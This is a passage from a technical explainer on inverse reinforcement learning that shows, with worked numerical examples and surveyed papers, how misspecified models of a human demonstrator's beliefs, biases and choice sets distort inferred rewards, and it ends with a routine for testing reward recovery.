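This works because two clips that end in the same place have the same V, so the choice between them depends only on the rewards along the way. The clips also need to start in different places. If they all start on the same square and actions have predictable effects, reward shaping can still move value between r and V without changing any of her choices.

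Marklund and Van Roy prove that if r and V together account for all her preferences between clips, r alone ranks complete futures as she would. They assume that she has consistent beliefs about what follows each clip, and that under these beliefs no clip permanently affects how often the robot visits each state. Their proof therefore doesn't cover a viewer who thinks the robot can never leave square 0.

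Fitting V also doesn't help if the viewer misses something during the clip. Suppose one robot washes the plates in 20 minutes, while another immediately hides them dirty in a cupboard. The viewer values an empty sink at 4 and the wait at −2. If she sees only the sink, washing scores 2 and hiding scores 4, so at β = 1 there is an 88% chance that she prefers the robot that hides the plates. An observer who assumes she saw everything will conclude that she doesn't mind dirty plates in the cupboard.

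The observer can either model what the human saw or open the cupboard and ask her again. If hidden dirty plates are worth −3 to her overall, then more than 99% of the time she will now choose the robot that washes them.

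## Testing how a wrong model of the demonstrator distorts the result

An observer can collect plenty of evidence and still misread it. Suppose lunch at B is worth 3 to the student who usually eats at café A, but he thinks B has only a 10% chance of being open. Lunch at A is still worth 1 to him and β is still 2, so he goes to B on 20% of days.

An observer who assumes the man knows B is open has a misspecified model, meaning one that doesn't match how the man behaves. The model still fits the data perfectly, because a man who knew B was open and valued it at 0.3 would also go there on 20% of days. After 100 lunches, the observer estimates the value of B at about 0.3, give or take 0.25. After 10,000 lunches, the margin shrinks to 0.025, but the estimate is still a tenth of the true value.

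### Why the posterior settles on the wrong reward

Write π for the demonstrator's real choice probabilities, and KL(π, R) for how far the model's predictions under reward function R are from them. On average, each new choice raises the logarithm of the odds of R₁ over R₂ by

KL(π, R₂) − KL(π, R₁)

The true reward function affects this expression only through the behaviour it produces. The posterior therefore concentrates on whichever candidate best predicts that behaviour under the observer's assumptions. For the student, the difference between 0.3 and 3 means that each lunch typically multiplies the odds against the true value by e^2.7, or about 15.

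*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the reward implied by a wrong behavioural model is still well defined, but may not be the person's actual reward. The paper separates this from statistical misspecification, where the fitted functions are too simple to represent the policy or the Q-values. A more flexible neural network can help with statistical misspecification, but not in the student's case, where the fit is already perfect.

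*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) shows the same thing happening day by day. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. Doing the work gives her a utility of −1, finishing gives her a reward of R, and each day of delay slightly reduces that reward. She puts the task off until the last day. One observer assumes that she plans optimally apart from random noise of unknown size. After six days of waiting, this observer is very confident that R is less than 1, which would mean the task isn't worth doing. A second observer, who allows for hyperbolic discounting, never becomes confident of that.

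When Alice finally does the work, the first observer's estimate jumps back to roughly where it began. But the observer can fit the whole sequence only by treating all nine choices as very noisy, so it loses most of the information they could have provided.

### Which errors do no harm

Skalse and Abate worked out which mistakes the standard models can tolerate, building on several earlier papers that include *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They treat a behavioural model as a function that turns rewards into a policy. The observer assumes the function f, but the demonstrator really follows g. If her reward function is R₂, the observer sees the policy g(R₂) and settles on some R₁ for which

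f(R₁) = g(R₂)

The model f is robust to g if R₁ is close enough to R₂ for every R₂, f can explain every policy that g can produce, and f gives a close enough answer when it is correct. The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, and an observer who knows the policy exactly, as if from unlimited data.

"Close enough" can mean that R₁ and R₂ have the same best policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. For an observer who plans to use the rewards in the same environment, the conditions are:

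| Observer's model | Finds the best policies when | Ranks all policies correctly when |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | the model is exactly right | almost never, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann, hard Q-values | she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | at most β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy, soft Q-values | no simple condition is known | at most the weight on entropy, 1/β, is wrong |

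The Boltzmann condition for finding the best policies covers even a demonstrator who is careful at some corners and careless at others, or whose errors follow some other formula. It doesn't cover the woman who thinks the café is shut, because on most days she takes the worse action.

A wrong β does not change the ranking, because it only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact for soft Q-values and adds that the demonstrator's shortfall, measured with the observer's β, grows with the square of the mismatch. Rescaling still matters when an assistant must weigh the inferred reward against something outside the model, such as the annoyance of an interruption.

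### When her beliefs are almost right

None of the three models is robust to a wrong transition model or a wrong discount factor. To check whether a small mistake about either leads to only a small error in the reward, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions with what they call a STARC metric. It first removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as reward shaping, then scales both functions to the same size and measures how far apart they are. A distance of 0 means that they rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The worst-case loss from optimising one function instead of the other is small if and only if the distance between them is small.

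By this measure, even a tiny mistake about the transition model can produce an error of 0.5 or more, which Skalse and Abate regard as very large. The result therefore applies to an observer who assumes T when the demonstrator's T̂ is slightly different.

Suppose the woman at the corner believes that she has a 74% chance of getting a table, but the true figure is 75%. A second reward function adds 740 if she turns in and finds the café full, and subtracts 260 if she gets a table. Under her belief, these changes average zero (0.26 × 740 = 0.74 × 260), so she behaves the same under both functions. At the true probabilities they average −10, so turning in is better by 1 under the first function and worse by 9 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs can be as far apart as the metric allows. Because the observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, it must infer the same reward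 function, which is at least 0.5 away from one of the two.

A wrong discount factor does the same kind of damage. A bonus of 900 now and a penalty of 1,000 one step later cancel at γ = 0.9, but leave a loss of 10 at γ = 0.91. The damage requires only that the demonstrator's actions affect where she ends up.

The café counterexample relies on an implausible reward, a gain of 740 from finding a café full. The theorems cover every possible reward function, including ones made of huge amounts that nearly cancel, and a sensible prior would give those very little weight. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards can help. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on what happens next, the café counterexample disappears. Even then, the Boltzmann model ranks policies correctly only if the wrong belief affects her behaviour exactly as a different β would. The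 theorems therefore show that accuracy about her beliefs guarantees nothing unless the observer also assumes something about her rewards, but they don't show that a 1% mistake usually ruins the inference.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct cases in which a tiny error in the model leads to a large error in the reward, by changing the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset. They then prove that under a further condition

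average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The divergence compares the demonstrator's choices with the observer's model of them in the states she visits, and c measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. Improving the model therefore lowers the upper bound on the error. Small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward in tests on simulated grids and *Lunar Lander*, with simulated biases and with a bias derived from human play.

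The condition is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues find that many natural biases satisfy this, but the sophisticated walker from the donut example doesn't. If the café is worth 9 to her, she takes the short route and eats a donut. At 12 she takes the detour, and at 24 she takes the short route again because she trusts herself not to stop for a donut.

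The two papers also measure the size of an error differently. Suppose one person prefers B to A by 0.001 and another prefers A to B by the same amount. At β = 1 they choose B 50.025% and 49.975% of the time, so a very small error in the estimated policy can make one person's reward look like the other's. Hong and colleagues compare the reward values directly, so they count this mistake as tiny. The STARC metric ignores scale, so it gives the two rewards the largest possible distance. Hong and colleagues' measure seems more sensible for an assistant choosing someone's lunch, because such a weak preference hardly matters. STARC is safer if a powerful optimiser will later pursue the inferred reward where the stakes are higher.

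### Biases that reveal preferences

How much harm do realistic biases do? Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this with simulated people, since nobody knows a real person's true reward function or can assign them a bias. They changed one part of the Bellman equation at a time:

| Part of the equation | Simulated bias |
|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Boltzmann noise |
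| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| Size of each reward | Gains and losses count differently |
| Adding rewards over time | Only the most intense moment counts |
| Discounting | Low γ; a short horizon; hyperbolic discounting |

To simulate an illusion of control, for example, they raised each probability to a power n and rescaled the results to add up to 1. At n = 2, someone with a 75% chance of getting a table would believe the chance was 90%.

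The main test used 20 random problems with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer computed the exact posterior, so approximation errors couldn't affect the result. When the observer knew the bias and saw 30 steps, every bias except the one about gains and losses revealed more about the reward, at its most informative strength, than perfect rationality did. Optimism revealed the most. Many other strengths made the inference worse.

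The donut shop example shows how a demonstrator's bias can help an observer infer her preferences. A patient walker who values the café at 12 walks past the shop whether a donut is worth 1 or 6 to her, so the observer can't tell which it is. A naive walker with k = 1 values the café at only 4 when she reaches the shop door. She goes in if a donut is worth 6 and walks on if it is worth 1, so an observer who knows how steeply she discounts can tell the two cases apart.

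Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward function they had, and the posterior probability of the true one was typically 25%, the same as the prior. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if their reward function put enough weight on speed, and the probability rose to 50%.

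These gains depend on knowing the demonstrator's bias. When the observer treated every demonstrator as a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10, the inference was often worse than having no data at all, as measured by log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. In one example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond her horizon. The Boltzmann observer infers that the small reward is nearly as valuable as the larger one.

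Modeling the right kind of bias, even without knowing its strength, often gave much better results than assuming the demonstrator's errors were noise. Mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another also worked better than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. Similarly, Giles and Chan found that a roughly correct model of learning usually worked better than none.

### Options the person never considered

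To use the Boltzmann rule, the observer also has to know which actions the person thought she could take. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheap one. Suppose she either likes flashy packaging, which makes the expensive bag's reward 2 higher than the cheap one's, or cares about price, which makes it 2 lower. At β = 1, a robot that thinks she compared both bags treats one purchase as 7 to 1 evidence that she likes the packaging. After five purchases, the evidence is about 22,000 to 1. But if she only ever noticed the expensive bag, her purchases are no evidence of which bag she prefers.

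Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors by which options are on the person's real list and which are on the robot's. They then simulated 24 cases of each kind in grids with patches of lava, and measured how much true reward the robot lost by using the wrong list:

| Who has the best option | Robot's list | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 | not given |
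| Both | Adds options | −0.04 | not given |
| Both | Leaves out some and adds others | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| Only the robot's list | Adds options | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Only the robot's list | Leaves out some and adds others | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes didn't change the robot's behaviour. The first two averages cancel by design, because swapping the two lists turns one kind of error into the other. The robot tended to be overconfident when the lists were too short and underconfident when they were too long.

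The severe failures are in the last row. Suppose someone can get lunch only from a canteen or a vending machine, and she picks the canteen. An observer who thinks she was choosing between the canteen and two good cafés concludes that she prefers the worst food of the three. If the observer's list also included the vending machine, the observer would at least learn that she prefers the canteen to the vending machine.

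Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest listing too many options rather than too few. This makes the worst errors less likely, but it doesn't help in the peanut example, where the robot's list was already too long, or when someone wrongly thinks a café is shut.

A doctor's good decision can look like a mistake if it was based on a sign that never reached the medical record. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. If a small and plausible change is enough, an analyst should check for missing information before blaming the doctor's judgement.

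### A test routine

An observer can look for these failures before relying on an inferred reward function:

1. Choose some reward functions and simulate demonstrators who act on them. Let some follow the observer's model and give others biases that the model leaves out.
2. Infer the rewards, and compare the posterior probability of the true ones with the prior.
3. Predict what the demonstrators will do in environments not used for the inference, and compare this with what they actually do.
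4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 under rival behavioural models.
5. Plan with each inferred reward function and measure the return of the resulting policy under the true one.

The table applies this to the student, who went to B on 20 of 100 days. The true value of lunch at B is 3, and the observers start with equal prior probability on 0.3 and 3. The second observer is also unsure what the student believes, and gives equal prior probability to the student being certain that B is open and to the student thinking there is a 10% chance that it is.

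| Check | Assumes he knows B is open | Allows for a false belief | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that B is worth 3 | almost 0 | 47% | |
| Lunches at B if nothing changes | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Lunches at B once he learns it is open | 20% | 57% | 98% |
| Return per lunch if an assistant chooses | 1 | 3 | 3 at best |

An assistant that ignored the data and used the average reward under the prior would also have chosen B, for a return of 3. The first observer's assistant therefore did worse than it would have without any inference, as in the tests by Chan and colleagues. To make such scores comparable across tasks, *MAVRL* (2026), which tests a method that learns from several kinds of feedback, uses a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and a nearly optimal one scores 100. The first observer's assistant would score −100 on that scale, because choosing a café at random would earn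 2. In one of the *MAVRL* tests, the simulated demonstrators have a β of 0.1 but the observer assumes 10.

Recovery tests cover only the biases someone thought to simulate, one or two at a time, while real people combine them. If the simulated demonstrators all follow the observer's own model, success shows little more than that the code works. Including some demonstrators like this is still useful, because a failure with them points to a bug or ambiguous data rather than a missing bias.

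Testing a model by its predictions misses any error that leaves behaviour unchanged in the environments tested. In the table, the two observers differ clearly only once the student learns something new, so the held-out environments should change what people believe as well as where things are. Even then, high accuracy can mislead. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small mistakes about the plan would make it look worse. In practice, Shah and colleagues' learned planner predicted moves well but recovered almost none of the reward. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what the person does on day 100.

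Agreement between models is reassuring only if they differ in the assumption that might be wrong. Optimal, Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy observers would all undervalue café B, because all three assume the student knows it is open.

The return under the true reward comes closest to what an assistant's user cares about, but it depends on the environment. If B really were shut, both observers' assistants would send the student to A and score the same. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments magnify even small errors in the reward, so a good score in one environment doesn't guarantee a good score in another. The tester should use several environments, including some where the best action differs between the candidate reward functions.

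When the demonstrator is a real person, the observer can still compare predictions and try rival models. To check the inferred reward or the return, the observer needs a task with known rewards, such as the student's parcel deliveries, but the student may make different mistakes in that task.
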